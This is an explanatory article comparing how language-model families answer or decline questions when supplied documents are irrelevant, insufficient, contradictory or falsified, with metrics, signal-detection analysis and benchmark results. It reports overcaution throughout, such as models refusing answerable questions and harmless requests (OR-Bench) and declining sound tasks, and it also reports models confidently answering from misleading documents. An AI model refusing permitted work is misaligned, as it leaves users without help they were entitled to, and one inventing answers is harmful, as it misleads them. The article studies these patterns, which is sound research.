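# Do some language-model families answer and others decline when the evidence is noisy or misleading?

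## What does it mean for a model to be aggressive or conservative?

People use language models to answer questions about documents, such as a contract, medical notes, or web pages from a search. Often the documents do not settle the question. They may be off topic, lack the fact the reader needs, contradict each other, or be wrong. Models that tend to answer anyway are called aggressive, and models that tend to reply that the documents do not support an answer are called conservative.

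Commentators often describe whole brands of model as aggressive or conservative. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI, called two of Anthropic's Claude models "particularly conservative" and found that OpenAI's GPT models had the highest rates of invented answers. Whether such a difference follows the brand is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

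### Where an answer comes from

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which end up storing many facts. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI or Gemini from Google. A family includes several generations of small and large models, so two members can have less in common than the name suggests.

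A model can answer a question from what training stored in its weights or from the context, meaning the other text it receives with the question, such as instructions and documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls the first "parametric knowledge" and the second "contextual knowledge". A model can name the capital of France from its weights alone, but it needs the context to answer what clause 14 of somebody's lease permits.

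In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks for passages related to the question and places the best matches in the model's context, and the model writes its answer from them. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude largely work this way. RAG gives a model access to recent or private facts that it could not have learned in training, but the search program can also retrieve irrelevant or misleading passages.

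When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can follow either one. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) found studies in which models stuck to their memory and studies in which they followed the document. It also describes work that found both behaviours. Models readily accepted a coherent document when it was the only evidence, but favoured their memory when one document agreed with it and another did not. Augenstein reports a surprising result from her own group, in which a doctored passage overrode the model's memory more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often.

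All this complicates any test of caution. A model that answers from thin documents may be guessing, or it may simply know.

### Kinds of noise

Noisy context contains irrelevant, insufficient, contradictory or false material. An invented example helps show the difference between these kinds. Suppose a model is asked what year Marlow Bay lighthouse got its first electric lamp. The true answer is 1931, and a good passage would read, "In 1931 the harbour board removed the oil burner at Marlow Bay lighthouse and fitted its first electric lamp." The lighthouse does not exist, so no model can have learned the date in training.

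| Kind of noise | Example passage |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | "Barn owls hunt mostly at dusk and swallow small prey whole." |
| Distractor | "The lighthouse at Marlow Point, up the coast, got its first electric lamp in 1926." |
| Missing information | "Marlow Bay lighthouse once burned oil. Ships can see its electric lamp from eighteen miles out." |
| Contradiction | From a harbour history: "The first electric lamp came in 1931." From a keeper's memoir: "We had no electric lamp until 1934." |
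| Planted false document | From a visitor leaflet that a tester wrote: "Marlow Bay lighthouse got its first electric lamp in 1948." |

A distractor is more likely to mislead a model than irrelevant text, which mostly just makes the input longer, because a distractor resembles an answer. Chroma asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and wrote four distractors that each got one detail wrong: the advice came from a professor, was the worst advice, dated from high school, or was advice the narrator no longer believed.

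A passage may lack only part of the information needed to answer a question. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied passages that are accurate but too general. Their example is a question about which specific disease lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader group. Such a passage rules out many wrong answers without identifying the right one, and it often leads models to guess.

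Cattan and colleagues expect a model to handle contradictions between pages according to their cause. If one page is out of date, the model should go with the newer page. If researchers or commentators disagree, it should summarize the positions neutrally. If one page is simply mistaken, the model should disregard that page.

Tests that plant false documents differ in whether the other documents can expose the error, and this affects whether declining counts as correct. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took a passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer of a song and replaced her name with Anne Archer. The other passages did not contain the answer, so the test counts declining as the only right response. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test for AI agents that search through document collections, leaves the evidence for the right answer in the collection. One of its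 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but the testers add a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication. An agent can still find the right answer by checking the records, so declining would be a failure, though a less harmful one than naming Orison.

Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Falsehood seems much rarer, at least near the top of search results. Cattan and colleagues had experts label the search results for 458 questions, chosen because they were likely to produce conflicts, and the experts found misinformation in the results for five of them. Most of the evidence about false documents therefore comes from documents that researchers falsified for their experiments.

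### The possible responses

Asked about the lighthouse, a model can do four things:

- give the correct answer, 1931;
- give a wrong answer, perhaps 1926 from the distractor or 1948 from the leaflet;
- decline, with something like "the documents do not give the year";
- report the conflict, for instance that a harbour history has 1931, a keeper's memoir has 1934, and nothing in the documents decides between them.

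Declining because the evidence, or the model's own knowledge, does not support an answer is called rejection. Many papers use "abstention" or "refusal" for the same thing. Whether a rejection is a good response depends on what was in the context. If the good passage sits there among the owls and the other lighthouse, the model should find it and answer 1931, and declining is a false rejection. If the context holds only the distractor, the model should decline, and naming any year is a false commitment. (It is a false commitment even if the year happens to be 1931, since the model had no way to know.)

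An aggressive model tends to answer even when the evidence is weak. It makes more false commitments (answering when it should decline) and fewer false rejections (declining when it should answer) than a conservative model that reads the documents equally well. It can be thought of as having a higher rejection threshold, meaning that it takes more doubt to make it decline.

Measuring a model's threshold for answering takes more than one reply, and the test has to include questions that the documents do answer, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found some models that refused more than 60% of answerable questions and others that answered confidently despite critical defects in the text. A model that answers the supported questions and declines the unsupported ones is good at telling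 them apart, so it is neither aggressive nor conservative in any interesting sense.

The threshold also depends on the kind of noise. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as one of the options. Some questions came with a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its broader group, and others with a page that mentioned only the group.

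| Model | Declined when the page mentioned neither | Declined when the page mentioned only the group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% |

About half of the extra answers were wrong. The two columns involve different questions, so the researchers also edited pages that had originally named the disease. Models were more likely to answer with a vague hint than with no hint: replacing the disease's name with that of its group produced 17.4 points fewer rejections than deleting the sentence.

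Qwen2.5 7B is clearly conservative on silent pages, but it answers nearly half the time on vague ones. The three models still rank in the same order in both columns, so it seems safest to use "aggressive" and "conservative" to compare models on the same material rather than to describe a fixed property of one model.

Scoring rules also differ, particularly for replies that report a conflict. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. Muhamed and colleagues expect the model to refuse when a text puts a company's revenue at both $10 million and $12 million, and to give the contradiction as its reason. Cattan and colleagues expect a good answer to lay out a disagreement between experts. The same paragraph about the harbour history and the memoir could therefore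 count as a rejection in one test and an answer in another.

### Behaviour, not motive

"Aggressive" and "conservative" describe how a model behaves over many questions, not its character, and the same behaviour can have quite different causes.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) draws on signal detection, the branch of psychology that separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from the observer's criterion, or how readily they say yes. Of 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 were conservative, meaning they said yes less often than the rule they had been given warranted. But the criterion reflects every bias in the response, so a model can look conservative merely because it prefers one answer word to another. That preference accounted for most of the apparent caution in four of 16 models, while the other 12 stayed conservative without it.

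The same work gives some evidence that the leaning is real and fairly stable. Across 27 models, those that approved destructive actions more often also approved slightly exceeding a limit more often on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.88. But these were yes-or-no decisions about whether to act, and a model's readiness to approve an action may not predict its readiness to name a year.

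The word "conservative" is not always neutral. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses it for models whose extra training makes them decline questions they should have answered. In its neutral sense, the word describes a model's tendency to decline without implying that the tendency is good or bad.

### Rejection and safety refusal

Models also decline requests that seem harmful, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon, even if the answer is well documented. This is safety refusal, and it does not depend on whether the evidence supports an answer.

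Declining for lack of evidence is easy to confuse with refusing for safety reasons because the literature often groups them together. Wen and colleagues group three reasons for abstaining: the question has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or the reply would conflict with human values. Kirichenko and colleagues treat refusals based on policy, safety or copyright separately. In their example of a harmless question that calls for abstention, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

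A safety refusal and a rejection can be worded the same way. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons. Other reasons included the developer's rules and a claimed lack of ability, which covers missing tools and missing knowledge. "I can't help with that" could be either kind of response, and a reader can tell which only from the request. A count of refusals that mixes harmful requests with badly documented ones is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles evidence.

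### Two early tests

Researchers were asking programs to decline unanswerable questions well before chatbots. The 2016 reading test SQuAD paired paragraphs with questions whose answers were always in the text, so a program could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer. Paid workers wrote these questions to look answerable and made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty but never names it, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph mentions separately.

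The best program scored 66.3 out of 100, against 89.5 for people. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9. When programs or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the tempting answer about half the time.

These programs had an explicit rejection threshold. Each one estimated the probability that a question had no answer and declined to answer if the estimate passed a cut-off. For each program, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best score on a separate set of questions, then used it in the final test. A modern chat model usually has no adjustable cut-off of this kind, so researchers have to infer its threshold from its behavior.

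In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in RAG with a test called RGB. They wrote questions from recent news so the six models they tested could not rely on memory, and supplied five documents with each question. To measure "noise robustness", they replaced some of the documents with related ones that lacked the answer. ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.33% with no noise to 76.00% when four of the five documents were noise. To measure "negative rejection", they supplied only noise and told the models to reply with a set sentence about insufficient information. ChatGPT produced that sentence 24.67% of the time. Its rate rose to 45%, the highest of the six, when they counted any wording that amounted to declining.

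RGB also included documents with false information. ChatGPT answered 89% of one set of English questions correctly from memory, but 9% when the documents contained a wrong answer, even though the instructions warned that the documents might contain errors.

Both sets of scores are out of date. Programs had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by 2021, and the version of ChatGPT tested in RGB is many generations old. Researchers still use both designs, though. Kirichenko and colleagues include SQuAD 2.0 among their 20 datasets, and Setiawan still compares how a model responds when the answer is missing with how it responds when the answer is false.

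## How are correctness and rejection measured?

Testers label each reply as correct, wrong or a rejection, in which the model declines to answer. Dividing each count by the number of questions gives the correctness rate, the wrong-answer rate and the rejection rate, which sum to one. Most other measures combine these counts in different ways, and two such measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

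### Two invented models

Suppose Model A and Model B each get 200 questions with documents. The documents support an answer to only 100 of the questions, so any answer to the other 100 counts as wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 100 supported questions | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Model A, 100 unsupported questions | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Model B, 100 supported questions | 62 | 3 | 35 |
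| Model B, 100 unsupported questions | 0 | 20 | 80 |

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate | correct ÷ all questions | 44% | 31% |
| Wrong-answer rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 39% | 11.5% |
| Rejection rate | rejected ÷ all questions | 17% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 53% | 73% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + rejected) | 70% | 17% |
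| Net score | correctness rate − wrong-answer rate | +5 | +19.5 |
| False rejection rate | supported questions rejected ÷ supported questions | 4% | 35% |
| False commitment rate | unsupported questions answered ÷ unsupported questions | 70% | 20% |

Model A gives more correct answers, but Model B gives far fewer wrong ones, so a larger share of B's answers are right. Model A is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them. Someone who will act on the answers without checking them may prefer Model B.

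The hallucination rate comes from a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and rejections. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, so it can be high even when few of the model's answers are false. On the 100 supported questions alone, Model A gave 8 wrong answers and 4 rejections, so its hallucination rate is 67% (8 of 12), although only 8 of its 96 answers were false.

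The net score comes from the same benchmark. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a rejection doesn't change the score, so a model that declined everything would score zero. One wrong answer therefore cancels one correct answer, which will suit some uses and not others.

The net score also depends on the mix of questions. When half the questions are unsupported, B scores 19.5 and A scores 5. If only a tenth were unsupported, A would score about 65 and B about 51, with no change in either model's behavior. The two models tie when about 30% of the questions are unsupported, so a ranking by net score partly reflects how many unsupported questions the testers included.

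### Asking the same question twice

A rejection rate can show good judgement only if it is higher for unsupported questions than for supported ones. Model B's rejection rate of 57.5% is not enough on its own to show caution, because a program that never read the documents could produce the same figure by declining 57.5% of all questions at random.

Researchers therefore often use a paired design, asking the same question with and without adequate evidence. For example, they would ask when the Marlow Bay lighthouse got its first electric lamp, once with the passage that gives 1931 and once with only the passage about Marlow Point, up the coast. The question's topic, wording and difficulty stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the replies.

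Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, made paired versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. One version includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both offer the option "I abstain from answering". Removing the correct answer raised rejection by only about five percentage points on average, while rejection rates with the correct answer present ranged from 0% to 63% across models. The raw rates therefore mostly reflected how readily each model abstained in general. A weakness of the test is that the models never saw the research papers. A model that had not learned a finding had a fair reason to decline both versions, but the scoring counts declining the version with the correct answer as a false rejection.

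Paired tasks can also test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs, each with a sound task and a copy containing one flaw, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. In one flawed task, a file's own data lists its version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it goes ahead with the sound task and declines the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that declines at random with probability p passes p × (1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

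A model can't get a high paired score by treating every task the same way, but the score doesn't show whether the model errs more on sound tasks or flawed ones. The two best agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini handled 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones correctly, while Claude handled 76.5% and 79.0%.

Some benchmarks report mainly abstention recall, the share of unsupported questions that a model declines (30% for Model A and 80% for Model B). Kirichenko and colleagues also measure precision, the share of rejections that were appropriate (88% for A and 70% for B). They concentrate on recall because precision was generally high among their models, which seems reasonable for those models. Wilcox and colleagues use the name "recall" for a different calculation, which adds wrong answers to supported questions to the denominator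 and lowers the figures to 28% for A and 78% for B.

### Discrimination and threshold

Models A and B behave very differently, but they are equally good at telling supported questions from unsupported ones. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how well each model does this.

The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of doubt. These amounts form a bell curve for supported questions and another of the same width, centered on a higher level, for unsupported questions. A model declines whenever the doubt exceeds its rejection threshold. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the model's discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the model declines both kinds of question equally often.

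The rejection rates show where the threshold lies on each curve, even though the doubt itself can't be observed directly. Model A declines 4% of supported questions. In a bell curve, 4% of cases lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the center, so A's threshold is 1.75 standard deviations above the center for supported questions. A declines 30% of unsupported questions, so the same threshold is 0.52 standard deviations above their center. The two centers are therefore 1.75 − 0.52 = 1.23 standard deviations apart.

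Model B declines 35% of supported questions and 80% of unsupported ones. Its threshold is 0.39 above the center for supported questions and 0.84 below the center for unsupported ones, so the two centers are also 0.39 + 0.84 = 1.23 apart.

The general formulas use H for the share of unsupported questions that a model declines (the hit rate) and F for the share of supported questions that it declines (the false-alarm rate). The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations:

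d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. It is +1.14 for Model A and −0.23 for Model B. A positive value here means that the model leans toward answering. (Some researchers count acting, rather than declining, as the response to detect. That reverses the sign, so in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* a positive c means caution.)

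In this model of behavior, A and B differ only in threshold. Lowering A's threshold to B's level would make A decline 35% of supported questions and 80% of unsupported ones, as B does. If A's answers then matched B's, it would give 55 fewer wrong answers and 26 fewer correct ones.

The d′ calculation uses only whether a model answered, so it misses any difference in how often the answers to supported questions are right. It also assumes equal bell curves. Small tests give rough estimates. With 100 questions of each kind, chance alone could easily move Model A's d′ by half a point in either direction.

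Real models can resemble this pair. Liu and colleagues found a d′ of 1.78 for GPT-5.5 and 1.73 for Claude Opus 4.7, with criteria of 0.47 and 0.01, so the two models discriminated about equally well but GPT-5.5 was readier to act. Other models differed more in discrimination, from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average criterion was 0.20 for three Claude models, 0.25 for six GPT models and 0.70 for two Gemini models. On this test, the Claude and GPT families had almost the same average threshold, while the Gemini models leaned more toward acting.

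Values of the criterion c from different tests can't be compared directly, because c is the distance of a model's threshold from the midpoint between that test's own two curves. If the testers replace subtle gaps in the evidence with obvious ones, the curve for unsupported questions moves and so does the midpoint, which changes c even if the model's threshold stays the same.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses a fixed scale of evidence to try to avoid this. Its questions are about whether to use a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule scores how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is correct for any score above zero. A model's discrimination is measured by how steeply its rate of "yes" answers rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which that rate crosses one half. Discrimination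 on this scale predicted discrimination on three of four outside tests. The criterion did not consistently predict the criterion elsewhere, which is another reason to compare models only on the same material.

### What system prompts change

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. If a new system prompt makes a model decline more often, the prompt may have improved the model's discrimination or merely lowered its threshold for declining.

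Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects for safety refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or relying on evidence, each at three levels of detail with three wordings per level. They tested 13 models, sending each model the same requests under the different prompts. Ten models with publicly available weights received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. To save money, they measured refusals by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

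The average criterion fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. With this change, a model with a d′ of 2.36, about average here, would go from refusing roughly 73% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe requests to refusing roughly 81% and 7%.

More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse, without making them reliably better at choosing what to refuse:

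| Instructions | Average criterion | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a rule for unclear cases | 0.363 | 2.41 |

The differences in d′ in this table are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of priority did have some effect on discrimination, however, with d′ averaging 2.25 under prompts about relying on evidence and 2.46 under prompts about answering. Excluding variation due to the model and the level of detail, the priority accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion and 8% of the variation in d′. The choice of model mattered much more for both.

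The small samples make the three best-known models hard to rank, but the main pattern held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. The result still concerns harmful requests, and a prompt that only moves the threshold for those might do more than that when there is little evidence to go on.

Liu and colleagues found some sign of that in agents. They added a firm instruction to check each request for gaps and contradictions, and to decline if a check failed. Gemini 3 Flash became much more likely to decline, and its d′ also rose from 1.49 to 1.90. However, they wrote the instruction knowing all the flaws in their test. The instruction also left Claude Opus 4.7's d′ almost unchanged, at 1.77 compared with 1.73. Claude declined more tasks of every kind, including 40.7% of the sound ones, up from 18.8%.

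### Who sorts the replies

All these figures require classifying the replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth had about 2.4 million replies, and at that scale another language model, called an AI judge, usually classifies them.

Their judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw each reply without the request behind it. It labeled every reply three times under differently worded instructions and gave the same label each time in 75% of cases. Further AI judging settled most of the rest. A human rater who labeled 105 replies agreed with the final label on 72, including 18 of the 21 plain refusals but only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater saw as offering safe help in place of what the user asked for. Most of the mistakes on those 27 don't affect d′, because the judge usually called the reply an ordinary answer, and both labels count as not refusing. However, it called six of them refusals, which does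 affect d′.

Changing the judge can change the result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that stronger ones were less biased, but still biased. One of the stronger ones, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing. A majority vote among several judges doesn't reliably fix this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

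Judges also sometimes decline to score items. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a Claude judge that refused to score two of six safety items regardless of what the tested model wrote. If the scoring software silently skips such items, it averages over fewer questions than the report suggests, and if it records them as rejections, it counts the judge's refusal against the tested model.

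Even if the judge makes no mistakes, scores depend on what counts as a rejection. Agents sometimes stop work without explaining why. Liu and colleagues score this as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Kimi K2.5 stopped this way in 37.6% of the flawed tasks, and counting those stops as successful rejections would raise its share of passed pairs from 33.5% to 57.6%.

### Offering a way to decline

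Many tests include "Unknown" or a similar option among the possible answers. This makes responses easy to sort, but it can also sometimes lead models to decline when they would otherwise have answered.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. A meaningless option had almost as large an effect. One model, offered "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". There was little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

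The researchers then removed the option to decline and asked again about the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias rather than an inability. The result partly supports that interpretation, but a model that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would also score about 66%. The option seems to have led the models to decline some problems they could solve, along with many on which they would have guessed.

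The wording of the option to decline can also affect how often a model chooses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, some of them obscured by fog. In thick fog, one small Qwen model declined 85% of questions when the option gave the unclear image as the reason, but only 53% when the option was a plain "I don't know". Two other models behaved much the same with either wording. A comparison between families therefore needs to use the same wording for every model, though that wording may still affect some models more than others.

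### Safety refusals and provider filters

Safety refusals have differed greatly between model families, so counting them as rejections can easily make families seem to differ in how cautious they are about evidence.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, measured this in 32 models released up to 2024. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. They then selected about 1,000 that were especially likely to trigger a refusal. These are some of the refusal rates on that hard set:

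| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus: 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023: 57.4% | GPT-4o: 6.7% |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0% |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B: 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B: 3.0% |

Claude had a reputation for refusing most often, and among these models the Claude 3 generation did. But refusal rates changed as much within families as they differed between them, and Gemini's rate moved in the opposite direction from the others. The rates are far higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that at least three leading models had refused.

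Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Models that differed mainly in their threshold for refusing would show the same pattern. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.836 in newer models.

In some recent tests, some refusals came from filters that providers run separately from the model. These filters can stop a request before the model answers or block the answer afterwards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted filter blocks and the model's own refusals separately on Cui and colleagues' hard set. A filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals.

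The most extreme case is *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a benchmark that hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbook pages. Eisner used a program to prove that each puzzle had exactly one solution, so the evidence was always sufficient and declining for lack of it would always be a mistake. A filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed for technical reasons. In the remaining 14 attempts, the model recovered the hidden facts almost perfectly, scoring from 0.91 to 1.00. Its average score over all 600 was 0.023.

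Counting blocked attempts as rejections would be misleading, because it would give Claude Fable 5.1 a rejection rate of 97.5% and could make it look like the most conservative model tested. Blocking varied within the Claude family. The filter stopped 206 attempts by Claude Fable 5, 176 by Claude Opus 5 and 155 by Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591. Blocking also depended on how the puzzle was written. Claude Opus 5 got through none of the 120 puzzles in formal notation, though it answered many of those in prose.

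*GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, shows how much a score can depend on whether refusals count as failures. All 3,696 of its provider refusals came from four Claude models, and nearly all cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. Claude Fable 5 had 80% of its items blocked. It scored 36.8% on the rest, but would score about 7% if every refusal counted as a failure. Excluding blocked items is fairer to the model, but may still skew the score, because the items that get through a filter may be easier or harder than those that don't.

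Another approach is to send a blocked request to a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 with such a fallback, and older Claude models produced about 4% of the text in its main set of tests. The company labels the leading Claude entries in its AA-Omniscience results "Default Fallback", so a score listed under one model may include another model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes testers choosing between "pure" results, meant to capture the new model alone, and "practical" results, which include refusals and fallbacks.

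Testers can usually tell a filter's decision from the model's own if they keep the full record of each reply. The testing software documented by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, marks a final block by the filter with a separate code. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports refusals by the model, blocks by the provider and completed attempts as separate shares of the same total, so readers can exclude the filter when judging the model's own behavior.

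## Do model families differ when the evidence is buried, missing or contradictory?

Several tests from 2024 to 2026 found differences between model families, most clearly between Claude and the other well-known families. Claude models declined more often than GPT or Gemini models when the answer was missing or hard to find. They also declined more questions that the text did answer, which lost them some correct answers.

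### Missing evidence

To test what a model does without enough evidence, researchers first have to decide how much is enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. Contradictory information generally makes a context insufficient.

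A document can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false, so a program can label whether the documents are sufficient for a question without knowing the right answer. Joren and her colleagues, most of them at Google, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

They then had Gemini label whether the context was sufficient to answer questions from three existing datasets. FreshQA has questions about facts that change over time, with web pages that people chose as sources that should contain the answers. Many questions in Musique and HotpotQA require combining several facts. Gemini judged the context sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions but only 45% of the Musique ones, even though the researchers used the Musique questions that are supposed to be answerable.

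These are the shares of questions that three leading models of the time answered correctly:

| Dataset and context | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, sufficient | 89.1% | 89.1% | 73.1% |
| FreshQA, insufficient | 41.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Musique, sufficient | 83.4% | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| Musique, insufficient | 49.5% | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| HotpotQA, sufficient | 67.5% | 71.9% | 66.7% |
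| HotpotQA, insufficient | 49.4% | 59.5% | 38.3% |

Claude declined more than the other two when the context was insufficient, and it gave the fewest correct answers in every row.

Models were often right even when the context was insufficient. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, so a guess had an even chance. In other cases, the documents supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from its training. For example, one question was about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so a model needs to have learned the role in training.

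If a model is supposed to rely only on the documents, answering a question when they lack the necessary information is a false commitment. But Joren and colleagues count a right answer as correct however the model reached it. Claude therefore scores lower on insufficient contexts partly because it declines to guess or answer from memory. That can't explain its 16-point deficit on the FreshQA questions with sufficient context.

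The 115 cases that people had labeled give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Sufficient context: declined | Sufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: declined | Insufficient context: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 63 | 2 of 63 | 28 of 52 | 19 of 52 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 63 | 8 of 63 | 32 of 52 | 8 of 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 of 63 | 9 of 63 | 26 of 52 | 21 of 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 of 63 | 11 of 63 | 38 of 52 | 10 of 52 |

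With sufficient context, Claude was again the most likely to decline, and it made the fewest errors. With insufficient context, GPT-4o declined slightly more often than Claude and gave less than half as many wrong answers. The two Gemini models differed from each other more than Claude and GPT-4o did. The numbers are small, and a gap of four questions could easily be chance, but these results are a reason not to treat the larger test's ranking of the families as settled.

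Joren and colleagues also found that models declined less often when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rejection rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that having any text may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer when it should decline.

Some of the fall is appropriate, because Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to say it doesn't know the latest facts, and where most of the documents contain the answer. The three pairs of figures are also hard to compare. With documents, Claude answered about 64% of the FreshQA questions correctly, so it can have rejected at most about 36% of them, and its 52% rejection rate must describe some other set of questions. Still, Gemini looks the most cautious of the three models without documents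 and the least cautious with them, so it is hard to assign it one general level of caution.

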